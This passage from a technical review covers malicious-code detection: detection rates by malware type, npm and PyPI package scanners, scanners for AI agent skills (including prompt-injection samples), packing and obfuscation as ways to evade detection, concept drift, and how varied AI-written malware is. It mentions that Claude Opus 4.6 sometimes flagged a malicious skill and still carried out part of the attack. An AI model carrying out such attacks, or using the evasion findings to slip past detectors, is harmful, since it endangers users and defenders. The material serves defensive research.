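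Raff and colleagues' third objection is that answers take a lot of work to check. A coding assistant can run tests to find out, at least in part, whether its program works, but no such test exists for a verdict of "malicious". Experts sometimes disagree, and one may need weeks to analyse a single binary, compared with at most about 16 minutes for a radiologist to read a scan. *BinaryAudit* and the Mirai study avoided this work by using planted backdoors and published source code. These methods make answers easy to score, but they do not provide correct labels for new malware from unknown authors.

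The fourth objection is that malware authors can change their code once they learn how a detector works, whereas a benchmark captures malware at one moment. None of the evaluations above tested a detector against authors who were adapting to it, so the newer results do not resolve this objection.

Speed is another limitation. Raff and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Cisco in which several agents took 46 minutes to analyze one relatively simple piece of malware, which was not especially large and had no significant defences against analysis. At that pace, the system could process about 31 files a day, while deployed detectors handle billions of items.

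However, 46 minutes is short compared with the hours or weeks an expert might need, and Raff and colleagues accept that the time may be well spent. Even a system no better than a junior analyst could help if an organization ran many copies of it. They suggest sending simpler files to AI and harder ones to people. Cheap models can also handle some of the volume. *MalTotal* reports that more expensive models gave only slightly better results on software packages and presents DeepSeek V3 as the practical choice for large-scale use.

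Agents have also improved since the Cisco demonstration. The best score on *BinaryAudit* rose from 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 49% for a model released eleven months later. Claude Opus 4.5's five-minute discovery shows that an agent can sometimes be much faster than Cisco's, although the tasks were different. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that Project Ire had contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right.

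Project Ire's results on the unclassified files give an idea of how much expert work an agent might save. Its published rates imply that it flagged about one file in six, and that nearly nine out of ten of these were malware. About half of the rest were also malware, so experts would still have to examine every file it did not flag.

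## Detection rates for different kinds of malware

A detector's overall recall combines results for different kinds of malware, some of which look far more like ordinary software than others. A worm has to find other machines and copy itself to them, which few harmless programs do. A wiper, which destroys data, may need only the delete function that any cleanup script uses.

### What each type has to contain

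*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) gives recall for each type of Windows malware. The detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and its static features included short sequences of bytes and instructions. The malware came in equal numbers from 670 families, with 16,611 harmless files for comparison. The last column of the table shows these results, except for the wiper figure, which comes from the agent skills that Chen and colleagues scanned with SkillsMetric.

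| Type | What its function requires | Harmless software with similar traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Going through files, encrypting them and removing the originals | Backup and disk-encryption tools | 96.7% |
| Wipers | Deleting or overwriting many files | Cleanup scripts, secure-erase tools | 0 of 11 |
| Credential stealers | Reading stored passwords or keys and sending them out | Password managers, login libraries | 97.2% (all spyware) |
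| Keyloggers | Receiving keystrokes meant for other programs | Hotkey and accessibility tools | No separate figure |
| Downloaders and loaders | Fetching or unpacking another program and starting it | Installers, updaters | 97.4% (downloaders) |
| Backdoors and remote-access tools | A connection and a loop that carries out incoming commands | Remote support tools | 96.6% (backdoors) |
| Worms | Finding other machines or drives and copying itself there | Network scanners, deployment tools | 97.8% |
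| Viruses, which infect other programs | Finding programs and writing code into them | Patching tools | 88.5% |
| Rootkits, which hide other malware | Changing what the operating system reports | Antivirus and anti-cheat drivers | No separate figure |
| Exploit code | Input built to trigger a particular flaw | Penetration-testing tools, tests for security fixes | No separate figure |
| Denial-of-service tools | Sending traffic to a target in a loop | Load-testing tools | No separate figure |

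The closest figure for rootkits in the evaluations discussed so far is Project Ire's 83% recall on malicious Windows drivers, but not every malicious driver is a rootkit.

The random forest had high recall but raised many false alarms. Its overall precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4.4% of harmless files. If one file in a thousand were malicious, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

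Viruses had a clearly lower detection rate than the other types in the table with a Windows figure, which all fell between 96% and 98%. A virus usually appends its code to a harmless program, so most of an infected file is harmless code. Four of the ten families with the lowest recall were viruses, although viruses made up only 40 of the 670 families. The classifier detected 40% of the Pioneer virus's samples and 52% of Sality's. Most of the other low-scoring families were grayware, unwanted software that is not outright malicious.

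In this test, the classifier had trained on other samples of the same malware families, so it could rely on byte sequences that a family's members share. The similar rates for the other types therefore don't show that it recognized what the programs do. On families absent from its training data, recall fell to 81.5%.

Sandbox records gave lower recall than static features for most types, including spyware (82.9% against 97.2%). They gave higher recall for viruses, at 93.9%. The paper says sandbox records also work better for ransomware, but it reports lower recall from them (94.5%) than from static features (96.7%).

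In *RawMal-TF*, Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025) found spyware harder to detect than viruses. They trained separate classifiers for each of 14 types of malware, using equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. Spyware had the lowest average accuracy, 92.6%, and a false positive rate of 10.1%. They suggest that spyware shares more features with harmless programs. Phishing, redirector and "iframe" malware reached 100% accuracy.

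Those perfect scores probably have little to do with malicious behaviour. The three names usually describe malicious web pages, and Bálik and colleagues mention removing files that are not Windows programs only for a separate collection, sorted by family, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize a file format. The harmless files came from the 2018 EMBER dataset, while the malware collections date from 2023 to 2025, so age could have helped the classifiers separate the two groups for every type. The 14 types do not include ransomware, keyloggers or rootkits.

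### File formats

Joyce and colleagues report results for the six file formats in their EMBER2024 dataset but do not report recall by malware type. They trained a separate classifier for each format and tested it on ordinary malware and on malware that every antivirus product had missed at first.

| Format | ROC AUC, ordinary malware | ROC AUC, first-missed malware | PR AUC, first-missed malware | Malicious share of the first-missed test |
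|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.665 | 1.8% |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.465 | 1.3% |
| .NET | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.854 | 2.6% |
| Android apps | 0.987 | 0.910 | 0.237 | 1.1% |
| Linux programs | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.601 | 11.4% |
| PDF documents | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.784 | 11.8% |

The formats hardly differ on ordinary malware. Among the first-missed files, .NET programs were the easiest to detect by both ROC AUC and PR AUC. PDFs were the hardest by ROC AUC but had the second-best PR AUC. PR AUC rises with the share of files that are malicious, which was about one in eight for PDFs and about one in 95 for Android apps, so the PR AUC column can't be used to rank the formats. The ROC AUCs mean that a harmless PDF scored higher than a first-missed malicious one about 9% of the time, compared with just over 1% for .NET programs.

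On the same Android apps, a single classifier trained on all six formats had a lower ROC AUC (0.870) than the specialized classifier but a much higher PR AUC (0.764). The specialized classifier probably gave a few harmless apps higher scores than almost all the malware, which lowers PR AUC a lot but ROC AUC only slightly.

Joyce and colleagues also trained classifiers to label malicious files by behaviour, using 92 tags such as "ransomware" and "worm". Recall averaged 52.5% across the tags, and precision averaged 9.8%. A classifier can correctly flag a file as malicious and still assign the wrong tag, so these figures do not show which types of malware a detector would miss.

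### Malicious packages on npm and PyPI

EMBER2024 does not include script files. Much of the evidence for JavaScript and Python comes from npm and PyPI, the public registries where programmers download ready-made packages. Attackers publish malicious packages there, often under names similar to those of popular packages.

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 detector variants on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The results for five of the variants show how much detection depends on what counts as evidence of malware.

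| Detector | Evidence it requires | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any call on a list of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | Suspicious code patterns or data flows | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| GENIE | Strict data flows, such as three kinds of system data sent to one web destination | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| SocketAI | A language model's judgement of the code alone | 44.4% | 98.2% |
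| IntelGuard | The same model's judgement, with similar known malware for comparison | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Packj's high recall is not very useful because Packj also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages, or 86%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the two language-model systems to how each organizes the model's evidence. But the retrieved malware may not explain the whole gap, because SocketAI also prompts its model to challenge earlier findings of malice and reads at most 20 files per package.

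Guo and colleagues then divided the malicious code into 11 behaviours. GuardDog detected more than 94% of the packages that sent stolen data out or ran system commands. It detected only 27% of those that inserted malicious content into web pages and 7% of those that constructed code and immediately ran it. Its rules do not cover these two behaviours. IntelGuard also detected a smaller share of the web page attacks (62.5%) than of data theft (98.5%). The detectors analyze code meant for servers, while the web page attacks happen in the browser.

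Some behaviours are easier to detect in combination. The average detection rate across all detectors was 40.0% for collecting information about the machine and 72.2% for sending data out when each occurred without the other, and 85.4% when a package did both. One decision-tree detector's rate rose from 3.2% to 79.3%. Many programs have a reason to look up the computer's name, but far fewer have a reason to immediately send it to an unknown server.

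Credential theft was among the behaviours with the lowest average detection rates. Legitimate login libraries call the same functions as credential stealers, so features that record only which functions a package uses cannot distinguish them. The rate for Windows spyware was higher, at 97.2%, but that classifier had trained on other samples from the same families.

Three experts reviewed 7,787 package versions labeled malicious in the npm collection, and Guo and colleagues removed 1,367 of them (18%) as false positives. The experts mainly checked code flagged by GuardDog and OSSGadget, two of the detectors under test. This could favor those two detectors, because malware that neither flagged may have been more likely to drop out of the collection.

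Tests on newly published packages show how a detector performs at a realistic base rate. *MalGuard* (2025) tested its detector on 64,348 packages collected from about five weeks of PyPI uploads. The detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, which gives a precision of 78% and a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos that used suspicious functions harmlessly, and the other six were pranks. At least 0.18% of the packages were malicious. The true share and the detector's recall are unknown because nobody reviewed the packages it did not flag.

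In a 37-day trial, the detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found about 2.5 malicious PyPI packages and raised about 2.2 false alarms a day. Its precision was only 53%, but reviewers could easily handle fewer than five alerts a day. PyPI shut down its own malware scanner, introduced in 2020, after two years because it produced too many false positives.

Live trials can also show which behaviours are common among the packages a detector finds. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), 83% of the newly discovered malicious PyPI packages ran system commands. Only 14 stole information, and seven opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands. These counts may partly reflect what the detector is good at finding, and they are not detection rates.

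### SkillsMetric's results by attack type

Chen and colleagues tested SkillsMetric, their rule-based scanner for agent skills, on 16 types of attack. They divided these into attacks in code, attacks on the host system, and attacks that work through the meaning of the instructions.

| Level | Attack type | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Data exfiltration (sending data out) | 28 | 92.9% |
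| Code | Steganography (code hidden in other data) | 28 | 92.9% |
| Code | Code hidden with RSA arithmetic | 28 | 89.3% |
| Code | Plain dangerous command | 29 | 82.8% |
| Code | Code hidden with XOR encoding | 19 | 68.4% |
| Code | Other encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Code | Running a binary | 19 | 42.1% |
| Code | Running a remote script | 29 | 27.6% |
| System | Resource abuse, such as cryptocurrency mining | 6 | 66.7% |
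| System | Persistent backdoor | 11 | 63.6% |
| System | Changed environment settings | 9 | 22.2% |
| System | Host destruction | 11 | 0% |
| Meaning | Supply-chain attack | 2 | 100% |
| Meaning | Social engineering | 3 | 66.7% |
| Meaning | Prompt injection (instructions that manipulate the agent) | 12 | 41.7% |
| Meaning | Split module | 3 | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that static analysis detects attacks that leave structural traces, such as unusual byte distributions, a flow of data from a password file to the network, or a rare combination of software packages. It misses attacks that use ordinary operations to do harm. For example, a skill that deletes the user's projects folder calls the same library function as one that clears out temporary files. None of SkillsMetric's five checks flags that call, and a rule against deletion commands would produce many false alarms.

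Concealment can therefore make an attack easier to detect. Hiding code in other data changes the byte statistics and requires more code to extract it, while an undisguised deletion command adds nothing unusual. But the results for encoded payloads show that concealment does not always leave enough traces. Remote scripts probably score low because the harmful code is outside the skill, which contains only a download command like those in many installers.

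Code rules can't detect some prompt injections, such as a sentence asking the agent to delete a folder, because they contain no code. Chen and colleagues attribute the 41.7% detection rate to samples that also included blocks of code.

The conclusion fits the npm results, where detectors did well on code that collects data and then sends it out, but poorly on credential theft. It applies less directly to the Windows classifier, which detected 96.7% of ransomware even though encrypting and deleting files are ordinary operations. That classifier could recognize byte sequences from known families without inferring the program's purpose.

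The percentages are uncertain because each type has at most 29 samples. Even if SkillsMetric's true detection rate for host-destruction attacks were 24%, it would miss all 11 samples about one time in 20. Chen and colleagues also wrote the attacks themselves, so the percentages and the comparison between types depend on how they wrote each type.

A language model had different strengths. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out malicious skills in a sandbox and counted how often its output identified the threat, judging by words such as "malicious" and "warning". It identified 84% of the attacks that run a binary, twice SkillsMetric's rate, but only 56% of the steganographic attacks. They tested no harmless skills, so they could not measure a false positive rate. The model sometimes identified a threat and still carried out part of the attack.

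### Why averages mislead

Overall recall is an average of the rates for each type, weighted by how common each type is in the test:

overall recall = Σ (share of the type × recall for the type)

Suppose a test has 800 samples of easy malware types and 200 of a hard type, and a detector finds 98% of the easy samples and 60% of the hard ones. It finds 784 + 120 = 904 of the 1,000 samples, so its overall recall is 90.4%. If the hard type becomes half of all malware and the detector's recall on each type stays the same, it finds 490 + 300 = 790 out of 1,000, and its overall recall falls to 79%.

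SkillsMetric's results show the same effect. Its recall was 62.4% overall, with 68% for attacks in code, 35% for attacks on the host system and 50% for attacks through meaning. Attacks in code made up 209 of the 266 samples. If the samples were split equally between attacks in code and attacks on the host system, recall would be about 52%.

A high overall detection rate can hide a nearly complete failure on a rare type of malware. GuardDog detected 89.9% of the 6,420 malicious package versions, but only 7% of the 149 that construct and execute code while running. An attacker who knew about this gap could use that behaviour every time.

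Windows collections have a similar imbalance between families. In EMBER2024, 12 of the 6,787 families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier to name a file's family. Its average recall was 68% when weighted by the number of files, but 40% when every family was weighted equally, because it did much worse on small families. Reporting both averages would also reveal such differences between malware types, but a table of rates and sample counts for each type would be more useful.

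### Family names and repeated samples

Detection rates by malware type or family depend on labels, and most labels come from antivirus products, which name malware differently. Bálik and colleagues give the example of a file that different products might label Trojan.Zbot, Win32/Zbot.B or Malware.Generic. Only the first two identify the family, Zbot. Labelling tools such as AVClass and ClarAVy translate these names into a common vocabulary and choose the best-supported one.

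A file's type can remain ambiguous even after this step. One file in Bálik and colleagues' label data had 54 detections, of which six supported the label "adware" and six supported "downloader". Many programs have several functions, so one study may count a worm that downloads other malware as a worm, while another counts it as a downloader. Their detection rates for these types would then describe different sets of files.

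Researchers usually discard files without a clear label. Bálik and colleagues excluded about 12.1 million entries that ClarAVy could not reliably classify and another 4.2 million that had no behaviour label. This practice is more likely to remove malware that few products recognize. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware labelled from experts' technical reports, at least 42 antivirus products flagged every sample of the Cookiethief family, but some Gigabud samples had no detections. EMBER2024's labelling rule would accept all the Cookiethief samples as malware but not those Gigabud samples.

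Some evidence indicates that disagreement over names matters less than one might expect. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* found almost no correlation (0.083, where 1 is perfect) between agreement on a family's name and how accurately the classifier identified that family. This suggests that the most common name is usually good enough for training. But the test used the same names as correct answers, so it could not reveal mistakes that the products share.

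A score for identifying malware families is not a detection rate, because malware that is hard to assign to a family can still be easy to distinguish from harmless files. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) reports a family-identification F1 of 0.69 for Agensla, the lowest of 17 families, and 0.99 for DCRat. But Bálik and colleagues' classifiers separated Agensla from harmless files with an accuracy above 99.5%.

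Near-duplicate samples also distort these rates. If 90 of the 100 test samples for a type of malware are slight variations of one program, a detector that catches only those 90 scores 90%, while one that catches only the other ten scores 10%.

Attackers produce many such copies. Guo and colleagues extracted 17,285 pieces of malicious code from their npm collection, and only 5,699 remained after they removed duplicates. Part of the repetition came from campaigns that published the same code under many package names. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a malware family that produced new variants every week could still strongly influence the result for its type.

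## Why hidden code and new code lower detection rates

No detector can be right about every program, even when the code is fully readable. In practice, detectors lose far more accuracy because malware authors conceal their code and because new programs gradually become less like the ones the detectors were built on.

### A program that contradicts its detector

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved the theoretical limit for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs. The argument has four steps:

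1. Suppose a procedure D can read any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. It is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. It is then a virus, so D was wrong again.

D gives a wrong answer either way, so no such procedure can exist. The proof makes no assumption about how D works, so it covers rules, classifiers and language models. Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour does not avoid the problem. Under his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, though a legitimate one. Whether a given use is harmful depends on the compiler's input, which the detector would have to judge by reading. The journal version, Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987), concludes that defence against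 viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

The contradiction depends on CV containing a copy of D, which might not be possible if D is secret. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives a second proof that doesn't need a copy, based on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Evans takes any program P, redirects its file changes to temporary copies so that it can't infect anything, and adds a final step that infects a file. The combined program infects something only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Because the combined program contains no copy of the detector, the proof holds even if the detector is secret.

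Rice's theorem generalizes this result to any non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Encrypting files and sending a key over the network are therefore undecidable properties, like being a virus. The theorem covers only what programs do, so a YARA rule can still always determine whether a file contains a certain string. Errors become unavoidable only when someone infers behaviour from such features.

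### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and is always right. As Evans points out, a detector that labels every program harmless has no false positives, and one that labels every program a virus misses nothing. Useful detectors fall between these extremes and make some errors of both kinds. Cohen had already suggested accepting false positives and some missed viruses in order to detect many others.

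A detector can also avoid errors by answering "unknown" when it can't determine the right answer. That answer would be correct for CV, no matter what CV then does. But a detector that always answers "unknown" is never wrong, so an error rate means little without the share of programs the detector declines to judge.

The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle simulate a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, which would prove that it runs forever. But 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 states, a number with almost 40,000 digits, so this method has no practical use.

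The proof doesn't show how often a detector will be wrong about real malware, which has to be measured by experiment. CV is a contrived program, and Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, but no scheme can detect every virus.

### What packing and obfuscation remove

Packing stores a program in compressed or encrypted form, so its real code appears only when it runs. The file on disk contains mainly an unpacking routine and data that looks almost random. Obfuscation leaves the code in the file but makes it harder to follow. Packing and obfuscation affect each static detection method differently.

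| Method | After packing | After obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | No match, because the file has changed | No match, because the file has changed |
| YARA rule | Original text and byte patterns are usually unreadable | Still matches if its pattern is unchanged |
| Capability and data-flow rules | Mostly describe the unpacking routine | May lose track of calls and values |
| Trees on file features | Entropy rises and imports often shrink, but some header details survive | Many header details may stay the same |
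| Graphs and function embeddings | Mostly represent the unpacking routine | Represent a distorted version of the program |
| Language model with a decompiler | Receives little of the original code | Receives the code in a longer, less clear form |

An analyst can try to unpack the file before analyzing it. The simplest packers restore the whole program at once, but the most complex reveal only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. General-purpose unpackers often rely on the complete program being in memory at some point, which never happens with the most complex packers. Many unpackers also run the file, so using them is no longer static analysis.

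In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) obfuscated three worms that four commercial virus scanners had all recognized. The obfuscation hid values such as memory addresses from static analysis. Two scanners then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. The remaining detections relied at least partly on bytes in the worms' data, which the obfuscation had not changed.

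They also tested a research detector that was meant to resist such changes. It searched for programs that look up their own file name and pass it to a function for copying files, whatever other instructions they contain. It found all three original worms but none of the altered ones, even though the altered worms still did this. In the altered worms, the disassembler could not follow the order of the instructions. Even with correct disassembly, the detector could not have identified the two function calls or confirmed that they used the same name.

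Three worms are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the scanners are almost twenty years old. Moser and colleagues considered flagging obfuscation itself, but noted that this could cause false alarms because companies also obfuscate software to protect intellectual property. They recommended adding dynamic analysis, since most obfuscation has no effect once the code runs.

### Do classifiers detect harm or packing?

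Packing is also common in harmless software. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues reported that 75% of malware and up to 50% of harmless programs were packed, based on data from a security company's customers. They asked whether a classifier trained on static features can tell malware from harmless programs or only detects packing.

The researchers collected 50,724 Windows programs: 33,681 packed malicious ones, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones. They then packed these programs again with nine widely available packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 more files. Because they knew which packer had produced each new file, they could control which packers appeared in the training and test data. The main results are for a random forest with 56,543 features.

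| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packed malware, unpacked harmless files | Packed harmless files | 23.4% flagged, against 2.6% of unpacked harmless files |
| Malware from some packers, harmless files from the others | The same packers with their roles reversed | 0.01% to 12.6% classified correctly |
| Both groups from all nine packers | New files from these packers, plus unpacked harmless files | 12.2% false positives, 11.2% of malware missed |
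| Both groups from eight packers | Files from the ninth | 5.2% to 83.1% false positives, depending on the packer |
| Both groups from all nine packers | Packed files as originally collected | 7.3% false positives, 41.8% of malware missed |

The second row is the clearest evidence that a classifier can learn the packer. When the packers changed roles, the classifier was almost always wrong, while random guessing would have been right about half the time. The third row shows that balanced training data largely corrects this, but the last two rows show that the correction doesn't reliably work on unfamiliar packers. This matters because malware authors often write their own packers.

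Even the balanced classifier may not have been detecting harmful behaviour. Packers leave some details of the original file intact, and a classifier can use these even if they don't show what the program does. One of the most useful was the size of the program's initialized data. Malware had more of this data than harmless programs with five of the packers, but less with three others. Because the direction of the difference depended on the packer, it was not a real sign of harm.

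Aghakhani and colleagues wrote their own packer, which encrypts the entire program to remove as many of these details as possible. A classifier trained and tested on programs it had packed was still right 72.7% of the time, mostly because the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. When they removed file size and entropy and reselected the other features from balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

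Commercial antivirus products had a similar bias. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these, 564 were each flagged by more than ten products. Labels based on antivirus votes can therefore mark harmless packed programs as malware, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn the same mistake. EMBER2024's labelling rule could produce such errors if current products still flag harmless packed programs.

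### What newer tools have changed

Recent systems have mostly worked around packing. *capa* and Project Ire can both use sandboxes, which requires running the program. The KEENHash tests left out packed files that were hard to unpack.

Language models can work with obfuscated code that no longer matches a fixed pattern, but the evidence that they judge it well is weak. The three models in Böke and Torka's study raised more false alarms on altered IR. Böke and Torka conclude that simpler changes often fail to mislead the models, but they give no separate figures to support this. Raff and colleagues (2026) describe another old method that still causes trouble for language models, in which malware authors enlarge files, which can make them too large for a model to read whole.

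Concealment can also help a detector, as it did when SkillsMetric scanned skills with code hidden in other data. Obfuscation can thus hinder detectors that need to follow the code but help those that only look for unusual traces.

### Concept drift

Detectors can also fail on code that nobody has hidden. The data a classifier receives changes over time, which makes its training data less representative. This is called concept drift. Raff and colleagues attribute it partly to malware authors, who develop new methods when defences improve. Ordinary software also changes, because a new compiler or operating system version can turn similar source code into a very different binary. Malware authors can also alter a file to mislead a classifier.

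Many published tests hide the effect of drift because researchers divide their files at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, they split a collection into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so the training data will probably include at least one member of each family in the test. If a family first appeared in December, the classifier may train on one December sample and be tested on the others, but a classifier in real use before December would have had no samples of that family to train on.

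*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It tested Drebin, which uses features from a quick static analysis, and MaMaDroid, which uses patterns in the order of function calls. The table shows F1 scores.

| How they chose the training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
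| Newer apps for training, older ones for testing | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 2014 for training, 2015 and 2016 for testing | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. In the third row, a classifier can succeed by recognizing an app's age. For example, if the malware is older than the harmless apps, it will not call Android functions introduced after it was written, so any app that calls one looks harmless to the classifier.

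An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide the decline. When 90% of both the training and test apps were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 when the apps were divided randomly and 0.96 when the test apps were newer than the training apps. But a detector that flagged every app would also score about 0.95 here, so these scores are little evidence that MaMaDroid can tell malware from harmless apps.

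Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from that same period.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

They set malware at 10% of Android apps because published and industry estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%. A developer who screens a language model's output might need a much lower figure.

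They also introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarizes performance over several test periods. If f(k) is the detector's score in period k and there are N periods, then:

AUT = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1)) ÷ 2

The sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive periods. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, so its AUT is 1.75 ÷ 3, or about 0.58. A second detector with scores of 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 has an AUT of about 0.68. The first scores higher at launch, but the second is the better choice if nobody can retrain it during those periods. AUT doesn't show whether scores rise or fall, because the same scores in reverse order give the same AUT. Readers also need the individual scores.

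### How much drift is there now?

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, tested Drebin and a neural network that used the same features on 259,230 Android apps. They trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years. Removing the biases lowered measured performance by up to 50%, much as in the earlier study. Drift was less pronounced in their Windows and PDF data, but adjusting the training data could still improve detection there. The newest Android apps in the study date from 2018.

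More recent evidence for Windows is limited. The drop in F1 that Ponte and colleagues found on newer files may partly reflect drift, but those files also came from a different collection. EMBER2024 avoids this problem, but its test covers only the 12 weeks after the training period, which is too short to show how detection rates change over several years.

Retraining the detector is the obvious response to new code. Raff and colleagues note that recent data are much more useful than older data against current threats. But recent files also have the least reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. A company that waits for stable verdicts trains on old malware, while one that retrains immediately has to accept more labelling errors or pay experts to examine the files.

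### Reading code as a model writes it

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can read a program before the user receives it. People normally pack a program only after it is finished, so the company has nothing to unpack or decompile at this stage. If the model writes ransomware, the company can see the encryption loop, the payment demand and the user's request. If the user later compiles and packs the program, antivirus software on the victim's computer may find little more than an unpacking routine.

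This advantage is smaller if the user asks for obfuscated code, because the developer then has to judge text that may be as hard to follow as the altered functions in Böke and Torka's test. But the developer can also see the request for obfuscation and any plain version from earlier in the conversation. The request is only weak evidence of harm because legitimate companies obfuscate software too. Early access also doesn't help with code that the program will download later. And if people run a model on their own computers, its developer doesn't see the output.

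Drift remains a problem for the developer. A classifier trained on malware written by people may work less well on code from a language model, and each new model may write differently from the last. But the developer knows which model wrote each program and when, so it can apply the first TESSERACT rule by training a classifier on output from older models and testing it on output from the newest.

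## Detecting malicious code written by AI, and telling whether it works

People wrote nearly all the malware used to build the rules and classifiers described so far. Language models could make both less effective. A model can write the same program differently each time, so the copies lack the shared text that a signature matches, and it can write in a style that was rare in a classifier's training data. But ransomware needs the same operations whoever writes it. This helps a static detector only if those operations also leave shared traces in the files.

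### How much the outputs vary

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much a model's malware varies. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a data-stealing program 200 times in Lua, a small scripting language. One part of the program finds files, another encrypts them, a third sends them to a server, and a fourth runs the other three in order. The model also wrote tests for the first three parts. The same checking program then ran each finished version, decrypted the files that arrived at a dummy server and compared them with the originals. They analysed only the versions that passed.

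For 100 of the programs, the model received only a description of what each part had to do. For the other 100, it also received notes on earlier versions and an instruction to write something different.

Hortea and colleagues compared every pair of programs in each group, part by part, using two measures. Structural distance compares syntax trees. It counts the smallest number of changes, such as adding, deleting or renaming a node, that would turn one tree into the other:

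structural distance = number of changes ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree

If two trees have 50 and 40 nodes and are 12 changes apart, their distance is 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors from UniXcoder, a model trained on code. It is close to 0 when UniXcoder represents two parts almost identically.

| Part | Structural distance, no request for variety | Structural distance, variety requested | Embedding distance, no request | Embedding distance, variety requested |
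|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Running the parts in order | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

The model varied its code considerably even without being asked. The encryption parts varied most, although 89 of the 100 used the same general design, a Feistel network. When the instructions called for variety, only 31 mentioned that design, and no two encryption parts were less than 0.26 apart. The request had its largest effect on the script that runs the other parts, whose versions went from near copies of one another to about as varied as the file-finding parts.

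Analysts often group similar malware so that one finding can cover many files. When Hortea and colleagues grouped the versions by structural distance, 88 to 93% fell outside any group for three of the four parts. They attribute this to the request for variety, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 91% of the versions of the file-finding part fell outside any group even without the request. For the sending part, the request reduced the share outside any group from 81% to 2%. These shares also depend on how close two scripts must be to count as neighbours, and that threshold differed between comparisons.

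The embedding distances gave a very different result. With variety requested, all the versions formed a single group for three of the four parts. Hortea and colleagues consider this a weakness, because UniXcoder cannot tell the variants apart. It could help a detector, since one known sample might be enough to find all the others. That would work only if harmless scripts that do similar things were further from the malicious ones, and the study describes no test on harmless scripts.

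Plain signatures did surprisingly well. Hortea and colleagues searched for short sequences of code, up to ten words or symbols long, that many versions shared. They ignored sequences made only of Lua's keywords, operators and library names. For both the sending part and the script that runs the other parts, a single sequence matched all 100 versions. The other two parts needed at most three sequences. Every complete program contains all four parts, so a single sequence would have been enough to catch it.

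This 100% detection rate is a best case because the researchers tested the sequences on the same programs they had taken them from. The sequences also came from file and function names that the experiment had fixed in advance so that the parts would work together. A program that used other names would not contain them. The result does show that a rule can detect a whole batch of AI-written variants if the variants share a framework and the defender has samples from the batch.

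A working program cost $0.41 on average without the request for variety and $0.73 with it, so an attacker could afford a different copy for every victim.

### Scripts written to get past a rule

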